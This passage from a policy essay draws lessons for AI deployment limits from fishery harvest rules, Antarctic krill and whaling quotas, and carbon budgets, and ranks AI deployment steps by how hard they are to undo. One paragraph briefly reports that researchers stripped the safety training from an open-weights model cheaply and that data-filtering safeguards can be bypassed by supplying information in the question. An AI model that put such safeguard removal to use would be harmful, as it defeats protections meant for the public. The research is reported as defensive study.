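Countries differ on what should happen at the bottom of the slope. Da-Rocha and colleagues describe a New Zealand standard with two limits. The soft limit requires a rebuilding plan with a deadline. At the hard limit, usually half as high, all fishing should stop. Australia stops boats from targeting a stock below its limit but may let them keep what they catch by accident. American national guidelines require a rebuilding plan but set no stock size at which all fishing must stop.

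### Why the response is fixed in advance

A minister who cuts a quota imposes a certain and immediate loss on people who can complain about it. The cut also lowers the risk of a collapse some years later, but nobody will see that benefit. If the parties agree on a formula while the stock is healthy, they do so before anyone knows who will bear the next cut.

The quotas for Channel and Celtic Sea cod show what happens without that commitment. They cover a somewhat larger area than the scientific advice, so the comparison is rough, but figures from ICES clearly show that ministers followed the advice when it allowed larger catches and exceeded it when it allowed little or none. For 2014, the advice and the quota were both 6,848 tonnes. When the advice fell to 1,447 tonnes for 2017, ministers set a quota of 2,830. The advice rose to 3,076 tonnes for 2018, and the quota matched it again. For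 2019, the advice was zero and the quota was 1,610 tonnes.

They had a reason, since a quota of zero would also close the fisheries that catch cod by accident. They did cut the quota to 191 tonnes for 2026, but by then ICES was forecasting a spawning stock of only 104 tonnes for 2027, lower than in any scenario it had published a year earlier.

Writing a safeguard into law does not guarantee that catch limits will stay within it. The European Union's plan for the Baltic Sea requires catch limits that keep the chance of a stock falling below its biomass limit under 5%. According to FishSec's *Joint NGO recommendations on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities for 2026*, a campaign document, ministers set some catch limits higher than this safeguard permits for two years in a row. The headline scientific advice can also exceed the safeguard, according to the same document. For herring in the Gulf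 of Bothnia, the advice for 2026 allowed catches of up to 62,684 tonnes, with a 9–10% risk, while keeping the risk to 5% meant catching no more than 25,560 tonnes.

About five percentage points of risk therefore corresponded to 37,000 tonnes of herring. Tonnes are easier to picture than percentage points, so it helps to fix the percentage before countries negotiate. A fixed rule can't force a minister to obey, but it makes each departure visible and measurable. Without the 5% rule, FishSec could only have complained about greed in general terms.

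### Rules for stocks whose threshold nobody can estimate

Most of the world's fish stocks lack the data for any of this. ICES sorts stocks into six categories by how much scientists know about them. In the third category they have a survey that shows whether the stock is rising or falling, but no reliable estimate of its size and so no limit in tonnes. For many of these stocks ICES uses the "rfb" rule:

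new catch = last advised catch × r × f × b × m

Here r is the survey trend, the average of the last two results divided by the average of the three before. The fish-length term, f, is the average length of the fish caught divided by the length expected under sustainable fishing. It falls under heavy fishing, which leaves few fish time to grow old and large. The biomass safeguard, b, equals 1 when the latest survey result is at or above a trigger, and otherwise equals that result divided by the trigger. The last term, m, is a safety factor slightly below 1, which scientists chose by simulation.

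Suppose the last advised catch was 1,000 tonnes. The last two surveys averaged 9 kilograms of fish per hour and the three before them averaged 10, so r is 0.9. The fish are 4% shorter than they should be, so f is 0.96. The value of m is 0.95. If the latest survey is above a trigger of 8, b is 1 and the new catch is 821 tonnes. Now suppose the last two surveys were 12 and then 6. They still average 9, but the latest is below the trigger, so b is 6/8, or 0.75, and the catch falls to 616 tonnes.

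This calculation doesn't require knowing where the stock would collapse. The trigger is the lowest survey result on record multiplied by the familiar safety margin of 1.4. For cod on the Faroe Bank, south-west of the Faroe Islands, ICES (2025) puts the trigger at 8 kilograms per hour, which implies a lowest result of about 5.7. The trigger is a version of the known-safe level, but it has two weaknesses. If the surveys began after heavy fishing had depleted the stock, the lowest result is weak evidence of what is safe. And if scientists recalculated the trigger after each new low, it would fall along with the stock.

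The rfb rule also limits each change in the advised catch to a fall of at most 30% or a rise of at most 20%. Advice normally lasts two years, so a catch that has fallen by the full 30% needs two maximum rises, which take four years, to recover. Allowing larger falls than rises is sensible because surveys are noisy, and mistakenly raising the catch does more lasting harm than mistakenly lowering it.

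A limit on cuts can be dangerous, though. If a stock halves while the catch falls by only 30%, boats take a 40% larger share of what remains, so the limit on change does not apply once the survey is below the trigger.

For stocks with only catch or landings records, ICES bases its advice on recent catches and can subtract 20% as a buffer. Scientists advise smaller catches when they know less about a stock, which gives the industry a reason to help pay for better data.

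### The krill trigger level

Under a simpler rule, the catch in the Antarctic krill fishery must stay near past levels until managers know enough to spread a larger catch safely. Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, penguins and seals depend on. Twenty-six countries and the European Union manage the fishery through the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR).

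The commission calculated a nominal limit by simulation. CCAMLR (2025) describes how scientists repeatedly simulated a krill population over 20 years of fishing and found two harvest rates. One gave a 10% chance that the spawning stock would at some point fall below a fifth of its unfished level. The other left the typical stock at 75% of its unfished level after 20 years, so that predators would still have enough to eat. The scientists multiplied the lower rate, about 9.3%, by an estimated 60.3 million tonnes of krill in the south-west Atlantic, which gave a limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year.

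The commission allows boats to catch far less than that. Since 2007 a "trigger level" has capped the total at 620,000 tonnes until the commission agrees how to divide a larger catch between smaller areas. Unlike the trigger in a harvest control rule, this one stops the catch outright. The figure is the sum of the highest catches that boats had reported from each part of the region. Those records came from different years, so when the commission adopted the cap, nobody had ever caught 620,000 tonnes in a single season, and the effect of doing so on the ecosystem was untested.

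The trigger level is about 11% of the nominal limit and less than 1% of the 63 million tonnes that a 2019 survey estimated, according to The Fish Site (2026). Even so, later modelling cited by CCAMLR suggests that the risk to the ecosystem may increase substantially as catches rise from the trigger level towards the nominal limit. Krill numbers also vary so widely that, even without fishing, the stock might have a more than 10% chance of falling below a fifth of its unfished level. If so, no catch could pass the commission's test.

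From 2009 a further measure divided the 620,000 tonnes between areas, with a ceiling of 155,000 tonnes around the Antarctic Peninsula. In practice this ceiling restricted fishing more than the overall limit did. The total catch never reached 500,000 tonnes before 2025, but in most years from 2013 the catch around the peninsula was within about 5% of its ceiling.

Members extended the area measure by a year at a time in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2024 they could not agree on another extension, and it lapsed. The table uses catch figures from CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026).

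| Area | Ceiling until 2024 (tonnes) | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| Total | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

In the first season without the area ceilings, the catch around the peninsula more than doubled. The fleet reached the overall cap for the first time, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early. PBS's *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure* (2025) links the larger catch to the lapse of the ceilings. ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026) reports that the fishery closed early again in 2026, on 12 August.

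In October 2025, Norway proposed replacing the fixed cap and nearly doubling the permitted krill catch. The talks failed. Matts Johansen, head of the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine, said some countries rejected the new quotas and China then refused to accept a protected area around the Antarctic Peninsula (De Augustinis, 2026, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*). Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that the October 2026 talks also ended without new krill measures. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reports that key members will meet before the next annual session to work on a revised krill regime for 2027.

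Where boats catch krill matters more here than the total catch. Supporters of a larger catch are right that 620,000 tonnes is a tiny share of the krill, but Matthew Savoca, a whale researcher at Stanford University, told De Augustinis that the percentage is misleading because it refers to an area about the size of Europe, while the boats gather in two small spots. Penguins that feed near those spots gain little from krill a thousand kilometres away. The commission still controls the total catch but no longer controls where boats take it.

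The commission decides by consensus, so a single country can block any new measure. Deadlock has preserved the overall cap, which stays in force until members agree to change it, but it ended the area ceilings, which needed renewal. Anyone writing a limit for a divided body should therefore decide carefully what happens when members fail to agree.

### Testing a rule on simulated worlds

Managers can test several rules on simulated stocks and keep the best, which they can't do with one real stock. Fisheries scientists call this method management strategy evaluation.

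The scientists build many simulated versions of the fishery, which might differ in how fast the fish breed, how many die naturally or how accurate the surveys are. In each one, a computer generates survey data with realistic errors, and the rule under test turns those data into a catch limit. Simulated boats take the catch, the stock grows or shrinks, and the cycle repeats for simulated decades. The rule gets only the imperfect data, but the scientists know the true size of the simulated stock and can count how often it falls below its limit. They reject rules that fail too often, and compare the rest on how much fish they yield and how steady they keep the catch. *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* explains that developers can alternate between testing and adjusting a rule until it copes with the uncertainties and strikes the balance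 they want.

The original case is whaling. The International Whaling Commission paused commercial whaling in the 1980s, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catches with the methods they had. Hammond and Donovan describe the response, which was eight years of work on a procedure designed around uncertainty and based on a catch limit algorithm. Its developers tested it against many possible errors in population models, whale counts and catch records. The commission adopted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota.

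The algorithm needs only the history of catches and occasional counts of whales, with an estimate of how far off each count might be. It combines them in a very simple population model. If the population is below 54% of its natural level, the catch is zero. Above that, the catch is

3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

where P is the number of whales, D is that number as a share of the natural level, and μ describes how fast the population can grow. With 20,000 whales at 70% of their natural level and a μ of 0.02, the limit is 192 whales a year.

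Nobody knows these three values exactly, so the algorithm calculates the catch for every plausible combination, weights each result by how well the combination fits the data, and sets the limit somewhat below the middle of the resulting range. The developers used simulations to decide how far below. They prepared versions that would leave a typical population at 60%, 66% or 72% of its natural level after a century, and the commission chose 72%. This separated the scientific question of what each version would do from the political question of how many whales to aim for.

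If eight years pass without a new whale count, the permitted catch begins to shrink towards zero, so a whaling country that stops paying for surveys gradually loses its quota.

### When the test itself is too easy

Fisheries scientists have since found that a rule can pass a simulation because the simulation leaves out difficult parts of real management. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, examined the program used to set target rates for about three-quarters of the data-rich stocks that ICES advises on. The program projects a stock forward but skips the yearly cycle of assessment and advice. In reality, an assessment made this year uses data up to last year to set next year's catch.

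The delay can cause large errors. If a stock is shrinking by 20% a year, two-year-old data overstate its size by about 56%. The Channel and Celtic Sea cod could be at their limit of 4,200 tonnes while the old data put them at 6,560 tonnes, well above the trigger. Scientists use forecasts to cover the missing years, but these rely on assumptions about young fish that nobody has counted yet. In the 2025 advice for that cod, such an assumption accounted for 90% of the stock forecast for 2026.

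Winker and colleagues put the delay and the assessment errors back in and ran 1,000 simulations for each of four stocks. For three of them, the official method's target rate carried more than a 5% risk of the stock being below its limit. For the fourth, blackspot seabream, the risk was no more than 5%, but the rate was still higher than the best long-term rate in the stock's own assessment. They also tried rates between about half and two-thirds of the official method's targets.

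| Stock | Target by the official method | Target with delays and errors included | Lower rate | Catch lost at the lower rate | Extra spawning fish at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 5% | 77% |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.530 | 0.367 | 0.260 | 5% | 80% |
| Pollack | 0.337 | 0.288 | 0.214 | 4% | 20% |
| Blackspot seabream | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 5% | 50% |

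The last three columns matter most for policy. Fishing far below the target rate reduces the long-term catch by about 5% and leaves up to 80% more spawning fish. Near the peak of the yield curve, risk rises quickly with a little more fishing, and cutting back slightly barely reduces the catch. Winker and colleagues conclude that ICES should treat the target rate as a ceiling.

Four stocks are a small sample, and part of the difference could come from other simplifications in the official program, which merges males and females into one group. But both methods used the same model for pollack, and its target still fell by 15%.

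Their own test also used two shortcuts that could each make a rule look safer than it is. It used a single simulated world for each stock, and it added random errors to the true stock size instead of redoing the full assessment every year.

### What simulation cannot catch

Testing a rule in a thousand simulated worlds reveals very little if they all share a false assumption. The tests of the whaling algorithm had such a gap, even though they were more thorough than those of any fishing rule of its time. Martien, Gregovich and Punt note in *Defining the appropriate ‘Unit-To-Conserve’ under the International Whaling Commission’s Revised Management Procedure* that most of the original trials assumed a single population, or two that never mixed after the start. None tested a range of rates of movement between groups. Suppose 2,000 whales live near the coast and 8,000 live far offshore. A yearly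 quota of 100 is 1% of the total, but 5% of the coastal group if whalers take them all there. That could wipe out the coastal group if few whales arrive from offshore. The krill fishery has the same problem with its two crowded fishing grounds.

Finding this takes someone who disagrees with the modellers about how the world works and has a say in which scenarios are tested. More simulations of the same kind would not have revealed it.

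Slow surveys are a more ordinary weakness. The krill limit of 5.61 million tonnes still relies on a survey from 2000, although scientists have since reanalysed that survey and surveyed the region again. Without new measurements, a formula designed to respond to them leaves the cap fixed while people believe it is adaptive.

The hardest problem is a lasting change in how productive a stock is. ICES considers its target rates and triggers valid for no more than 5 to 10 years, because food, predators and the climate all change. For 2026 it advised zero catch for cod, haddock, whiting and herring in the Celtic Sea, and Baird Maritime's *ICES advises "zero-catch" for key Celtic Sea stocks amid major decline* (2025) reports that ICES linked many of the region's declines to fewer young fish in recent years. In the Baltic, FishSec lists two cod stocks and a herring stock that show too little sign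 of recovery after years without targeted fishing. In such cases a rule can close the fishery, but it can't restore the stock. If scientists instead adjust the rule to the poorer conditions, they risk lowering the limit as the stock becomes less productive, as happened with northern cod.

### A checklist for a moving cap

These cases suggest eight conditions for a moving cap, which apply to AI deployment as much as to fish:

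- People outside the regulated industry can check the measurement, and new results arrive faster than the danger can grow.
- A published formula turns each result into a limit. Anyone who overrides it must do so openly and give reasons.
- Restrictions begin well before the limit and can go all the way to zero.
- The cap can fall faster than it can rise, and nothing slows its fall once the measurement is below the trigger.
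- Missing data tighten the cap.
- When the parties fail to agree, the existing limit stays in force.
- The cap covers the places where the activity is concentrated as well as the total.
- Before adoption, the rule has passed simulations that include delays, errors and overrides, in worlds that its critics helped to choose. The assumptions behind it come up for review on a fixed date.

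## Limiting what cannot be undone

Lowering a cap protects people only if cutting the activity also reduces the danger. A fish stock can regrow once boats catch less. But the warming from carbon dioxide depends on the total amount people have ever emitted, and a country that halves its emissions still adds to that total every year, at half the rate.

Methane behaves more like a fishery. It lasts about twelve years in the air on average. If people emit an amount E every year and a share δ of what is in the air disappears each year, the stock stops growing when it reaches

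E / δ

With δ at one-twelfth, methane levels off at twelve years' worth of emissions, so limiting the yearly rate also limits the stock. For warming from carbon dioxide, δ is close to zero, and the temperature keeps rising until people stop adding to cumulative emissions. The limit therefore has to apply to cumulative emissions, because holding yearly emissions steady would not keep warming at a known-safe level.

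### Working out a carbon budget

Warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted. This is partly luck. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel. The central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The remaining budget is then

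(limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes) / warming per tonne

Forster (2026) calculates the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. Human activity had warmed the world by 1.24°C on average over 2016–2025, and Forster allows another 0.10°C for methane, other gases and the loss of polluting particles that cool the air. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or about 360 billion tonnes at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. This amount is measured from the middle of the decade, so Forster subtracts 213 billion tonnes emitted since then and 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded numbers leave about 140 billion tonnes, while the published budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion.

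That budget gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and better odds require a smaller budget. The table shows Forster's budgets divided by 2025 emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) | Years left from 2026 | Budget for 2°C (billion tonnes) | Years left from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | 1,310 | 31 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | 1,050 | 25 |
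| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | 860 | 20 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | 690 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | 600 | 14 |

Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects record emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for the year, so people have already used up the 1.5°C budgets in the last two rows.

Even these odds are generous, because they cover only the uncertainty about warming per tonne. When Forster adds other uncertainties, such as how much warming past emissions have yet to cause, the budget for a high chance of staying below 1.5°C becomes negative. People would then have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to get back to the limit, even if all emissions stopped today.

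Emissions will take time to fall to zero. If they fall in a straight line, they add up to half of what a steady rate would have produced over the same period, so a budget B lasts 2B/E years, where E is the current annual rate. For 130 billion tonnes, that is about six years. Waiting a year at the present rate uses 42 billion tonnes and shortens the phase-out by two years.

### Nobody located a threshold at 1.5°C

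Governments negotiated the temperature limits behind all this precision. In the Paris Agreement, they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, a figure for which small island states had fought hard. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) argued in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment had ever defended 2°C as a safe level. Whether either limit counts as safe depends on whose losses people are prepared to accept.

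Research on tipping points gives reasons to worry about this range. The most widely used estimates come from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022).

| System | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time the change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | About 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | About 2,000 years |
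| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | About 10 years |
| Abrupt thaw of northern permafrost | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.3°C | About 200 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C | About 50 years |

Forster puts human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C, which is inside the first four ranges and just below the fifth. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lowered the best estimate of the coral reef threshold to 1.2°C and concluded that reefs are already crossing it. The ranges and best estimates, such as 1.5°C for an ice sheet, rely heavily on expert judgement and are not measurements.

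The chance of having crossed a threshold rises with every tenth of a degree of warming. Nobody knows that 1.4°C is safe, or that anything in particular happens at 1.51°C. This makes 1.5°C a reasonable limit in the same way that 50 is a reasonable speed limit, but campaigners who describe it as a cliff edge will have trouble explaining why cutting emissions still matters at 1.6°C.

### How budgets fail

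A carbon budget is a small difference between larger numbers, so slight revisions to those numbers can change it substantially. If scientists change their estimate of past warming by 0.01°C, the budget changes by 22 billion tonnes, or about half a year of emissions.

People emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, yet in the latest update the remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C stayed at 130 billion tonnes. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* attributes this to a smaller rise than expected in estimated human-caused warming, which almost offset the year's emissions. The yearly budget from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, also fell by less than a year's emissions, from 170 billion tonnes for January 2026 to 150 billion in the next edition a year later. The largest revision came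 in 2018, when the IPCC's better methods added about 300 billion tonnes to its earlier estimate, or seven years of emissions at today's rate.

Revisions can also shrink a budget. Forster's 130 billion tonnes is about 370 billion less than the IPCC's budget from the start of 2020. Emissions since then account for about 250 billion tonnes of the difference. Scientists cut most of the rest because they now expect more warming as the air gets cleaner and has fewer particles to reflect sunlight.

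The budget also assumes that people will roughly halve methane emissions by 2050. Depending on how much they cut methane and the other pollutants, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the amount left for 1.5°C.

Scientists are right to revise the budget, since keeping an old estimate would be worse. But a minister who hears "about three years left" two years in a row may well conclude that the deadline isn't real. It would help to publish how much of each change came from emissions and how much from revising the estimate, as with the northern cod limit.

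Planned overshoot is a more serious weakness. Because the budget is a sum, a government can exceed it now and still meet it on paper by promising to remove the excess carbon dioxide from the air later. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 1.9°C if governments keep every promise.

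Returning from 1.9°C to 1.5°C would mean removing nearly 900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, if removal cools the planet as much as emission warms it. Even a tenth of a degree would take about 220 billion tonnes, or 4.4 billion tonnes a year for fifty years. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* counted about 1.3 million tonnes a year from newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, so these would have to grow more than three thousandfold to reach that rate. Planting trees removes far more today, but it needs land, and forests release their stored carbon when they burn.

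Removal may also cool less than the sum implies. Forster notes that the symmetry probably holds for a small excess but, in some models, less well for a large one. And cooling the air doesn't restore everything the heat destroyed. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) found that a world which returns to 1.5°C has a different climate, with different risks, from one that never exceeded it. The paper also estimated that the world might need the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes in case warming turns out stronger than the central estimate. If governments have already committed that capacity to reversing a planned overshoot, it won't be available to deal with stronger warming.

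A system can sometimes recover from a brief overshoot, though. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2019), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, studied systems with the kind of threshold found in the cod equation. Such a system takes time to collapse, and it collapses about twice as fast when the pressure goes four times as far past the threshold. To be survivable, an overshoot that lasts twice as long must therefore peak only about a quarter as far past the threshold. An ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt might survive decades of excess warmth, but coral reefs, which die within years, would not. So anyone planning an overshoot needs to know how fast the system responds as well as where the threshold is.

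### Britain's five-year budgets

The United Kingdom has had a limit of this kind in law for longer than any other country. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set five-year carbon budgets, each twelve years before it begins. The budgets cover all the main greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. If a cold winter pushes up emissions in one year, the excess has to be made up within the same five-year period, which separate annual targets wouldn't guarantee.

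The independent Climate Change Committee advises on each budget and reports on progress every year, but ministers and Parliament decide. The limits and past results below come from the UK government's *Carbon Budgets*, and the outlook comes from the committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

| Years | Limit (million tonnes) | Average per year | Result or outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 604 | 1% below the limit |
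| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 556 | 14% below |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 509 | 15% below |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | 390 | Well on track |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | 345 | Credible policies in place |
| 2033–37 | 965 | 193 | About three-fifths of the cuts have credible or fairly credible plans |
| 2038–42 | 535 | 107 | Delivery plan still to come |

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, a better record than that of most fisheries in this report, but partly through luck. Carbon Brief's *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses surplus* attributes the third budget's surplus of 391 million tonnes, about a year of national emissions, largely to the Covid-19 pandemic and other outside factors. The Act lets a government carry such a surplus forward, which rewards early action but loosens the next budget. Carrying over the full surplus would have raised the fourth budget by a fifth. The government declined to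 do so in 2024, on the committee's advice, according to the UK government's *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover*.

The budgets drop sharply between the fifth and sixth because Parliament set the fifth when the goal for 2050 was an 80% cut, then replaced that goal with net zero in 2019. A government can now comply with the fourth and fifth budgets and still be off course for net zero, which is why the committee says it must beat them. The plan for the sixth also relies on machines and other engineered methods of removing carbon dioxide to supply 17% of the reductions between 2031 and 2037, and the committee found little detail on how they would do this.

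The courts have enforced the Act against governments. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) reports that the High Court ruled two successive delivery plans unlawful, in 2022 and 2024, the first because it gave too little detail on how the country would meet the target. The current plan dates from October 2025. *How UK’s seventh carbon budget will deliver '£865bn’ in economic benefits* (Evans, 2026) reports that the group Carbon Reckoning was raising money for a new case, arguing that the seventh budget falls short of Britain's international obligations.

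But courts can't protect the Act from Parliament. MPs passed it in 2008 by 463 votes to five. On 24 June 2026 they approved the seventh budget by 332 to 94 (Argus Media, *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042*, 2026). The Conservatives have promised to repeal the Act, and Reform UK has promised to drop net zero. Prime Minister Andy Burnham recommitted the government to the 2050 target in September (The News International, *Andy Burnham sends strong message on UK’s net zero target*, 2026). A budget for 2038 binds people only if several future parliaments leave it alone. In the meantime, it gives investors a date to plan around and critics something to sue over, and reluctant governments have had to explain themselves in court.

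### Sorting AI steps by how hard they are to undo

AI deployment includes some steps that a company can reverse in minutes and others that nobody can reverse at all.

| Step | What undoing it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the company's servers, for selected users | Closing accounts | What users learned or built |
| The same access for everyone | Closing a service that many people rely on | The same, plus other models trained on its answers |
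| AI doing routine work in companies and government | Rehiring and retraining, over months or years | Procedures built around AI |
| Loss of human skill | Years of practice, while experts remain to teach | Gaps, if the experts have gone |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | New defences | The knowledge |
| Publishing the weights | Nothing reliable | Every copy |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access to it, because users never hold the model itself. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If problems had emerged in the first group, Anthropic could have cut off access before the public had any. It could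 not have erased users' knowledge of the software flaws they had already found, but the software's owners could repair those flaws.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and change the model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A company that stops offering the file still can't delete other people's copies.

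A developer that releases a model's weights cannot rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a Meta model for less than $200. A sturdier method is to keep dangerous material out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method to build models that resisted long attempts to teach them about biological weapons. The models could still use such information when somebody supplied it with the question, so an attacker with a good search tool might get around this safeguard.

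One advantage of open weights is their permanence. Researchers can study exactly the model that other people use, and a hospital that builds on it doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or withdraw it.

The steps in the middle rows are harder to judge because they become less reversible as people get used to them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then a popular model in its chatbot, with GPT-5. Nothing technical prevented the withdrawal, but users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A tax office that no longer employs people who can process returns by hand would have a stronger reason to keep its AI, and is unlikely to switch it off just because a regulator has doubts.

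There is also early evidence on lost skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The study also does not show how quickly the skill would return with practice, which determines where lost skill belongs in the table.

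A company's internal use of a model is easy to mistake for something reversible, because the model is simple to switch off. But if it has spent six months helping to design its successor, the successor keeps whatever the model contributed, including any flaw that nobody noticed.

### Whether anything in AI accumulates like carbon

The formula for methane gives a way to test whether a limit on the rate is enough. It is enough if the effects of a step fade quickly, but if they hardly fade, the total matters.

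Dependence on AI could level off or grow until it is total. Suppose a government department hands 5% of its tasks to AI each year and its staff lose the ability to do them, but training restores their ability to do a quarter of the lost tasks each year. The loss levels off at 5/0.25, or 20% of tasks. If training restores only 2% of the lost tasks a year, the loss keeps growing until staff can do nothing without the AI. Whether a given pace of adoption is tolerable or ruinous therefore depends on how fast staff regain skills, so a regulator would need to measure that as well as the pace of adoption.

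Research knowledge is more like carbon dioxide, because it accumulates. A method that cuts the computing power needed to train a model stays available to everyone who learns it, and later methods build on it. Pausing research stops this knowledge from growing but doesn't reduce it, just as a year without emissions wouldn't cool the planet.

Published model weights also last, but their dangers don't add up the way those of carbon dioxide do. A billion tonnes of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, whether it is the first billion this year or the fortieth. The hundredth open model of a given ability adds very little to what people can do with the first ninety-nine, while a single much stronger model could add a great deal. The danger therefore depends mostly on the capability of the strongest model anyone can download, rather than on the number of models available.

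The comparison with carbon fails in two other ways. Some AI deployment makes earlier deployment safer, as when defenders use a model to repair flaws that attackers' models would find, whereas emitting more carbon dioxide never makes earlier emissions harmless. Climate scientists can also estimate that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.45°C of warming, but nobody knows how much a thousand more AI agents or one more government contract adds to the risk of losing control. Even if lawmakers agreed on an acceptable level of risk, they couldn't calculate a "deployment budget" from it. The reason for carbon budgets still applies to AI, because slowing deployment doesn't undo what has already built up.

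### More evidence before harder steps

People who set limits without knowing where the threshold lies can require more evidence before steps that are harder to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the argument its standard form in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), writing about whether to develop a wild area. Because a developer can't restore the wilderness after building on it, waiting keeps both options open, which has a value of its own if new information may arrive in the meantime.

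Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights now or offer the model through its servers for a year first. Let p be the chance that the model has a dangerous ability the tests missed, q the chance that a year of use would reveal it, H the harm if the weights are already out, and b the benefit lost by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile roughly when

p × q × H > b

Say p is 5%, q is 50%, H is 1,000 and b is 10. The left side is 25, so the company should wait. Now suppose that offering the model through its servers also brings a benefit of 10, and that the company could cut off a dangerous model after it had done harm of 20. The expected loss is 5% of 20, or 1, so the company should offer the model that way today, even though the chance that it is dangerous is still 5%.

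Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on q. If a year of use would reveal only one hidden danger in ten, the left side falls to 5 and waiting is no longer worthwhile, because delay without learning only postpones the risk. Publishing at once might still be a bad idea, since the total benefits would have to exceed the expected harm of 50.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest, looked for misuse between stages, and reported no strong evidence of it. Before OpenAI released the full version, two graduate students had built and published their own copy. So q depends partly on rivals, because a company can learn from a waiting period only until someone else takes the same step.

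A common objection is that holding back a model protects nobody if people can already download a similar one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics should measure the extra risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including web searches. That is the right test for a single release but a poor rule for a series of them. If each new open model may be 5% more capable than the last because 5% adds little risk, capability doubles after about fifteen releases without anyone having to justify the doubling. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with both the latest model and a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on the date the rule took effect.

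Waiting can also do permanent harm, because patients may die while a useful medical model is still being tested. This is a good argument for providing the benefits in ways that people can reverse, and hospitals can usually get them through a company's servers. It is a weaker argument for publishing the model's weights, except where a hospital has no reliable connection or can't legally send its data elsewhere.

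For the steps in the middle of the table, the evidence should include proof that the step can be reversed. A ministry that describes its AI system as reversible could switch it off for a day every few months and have its staff do the work. The claim holds for now if the backlog is manageable, but if the ministry says it can't risk the test, the step is no longer reversible.

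## Applying a moving cap to AI deployment

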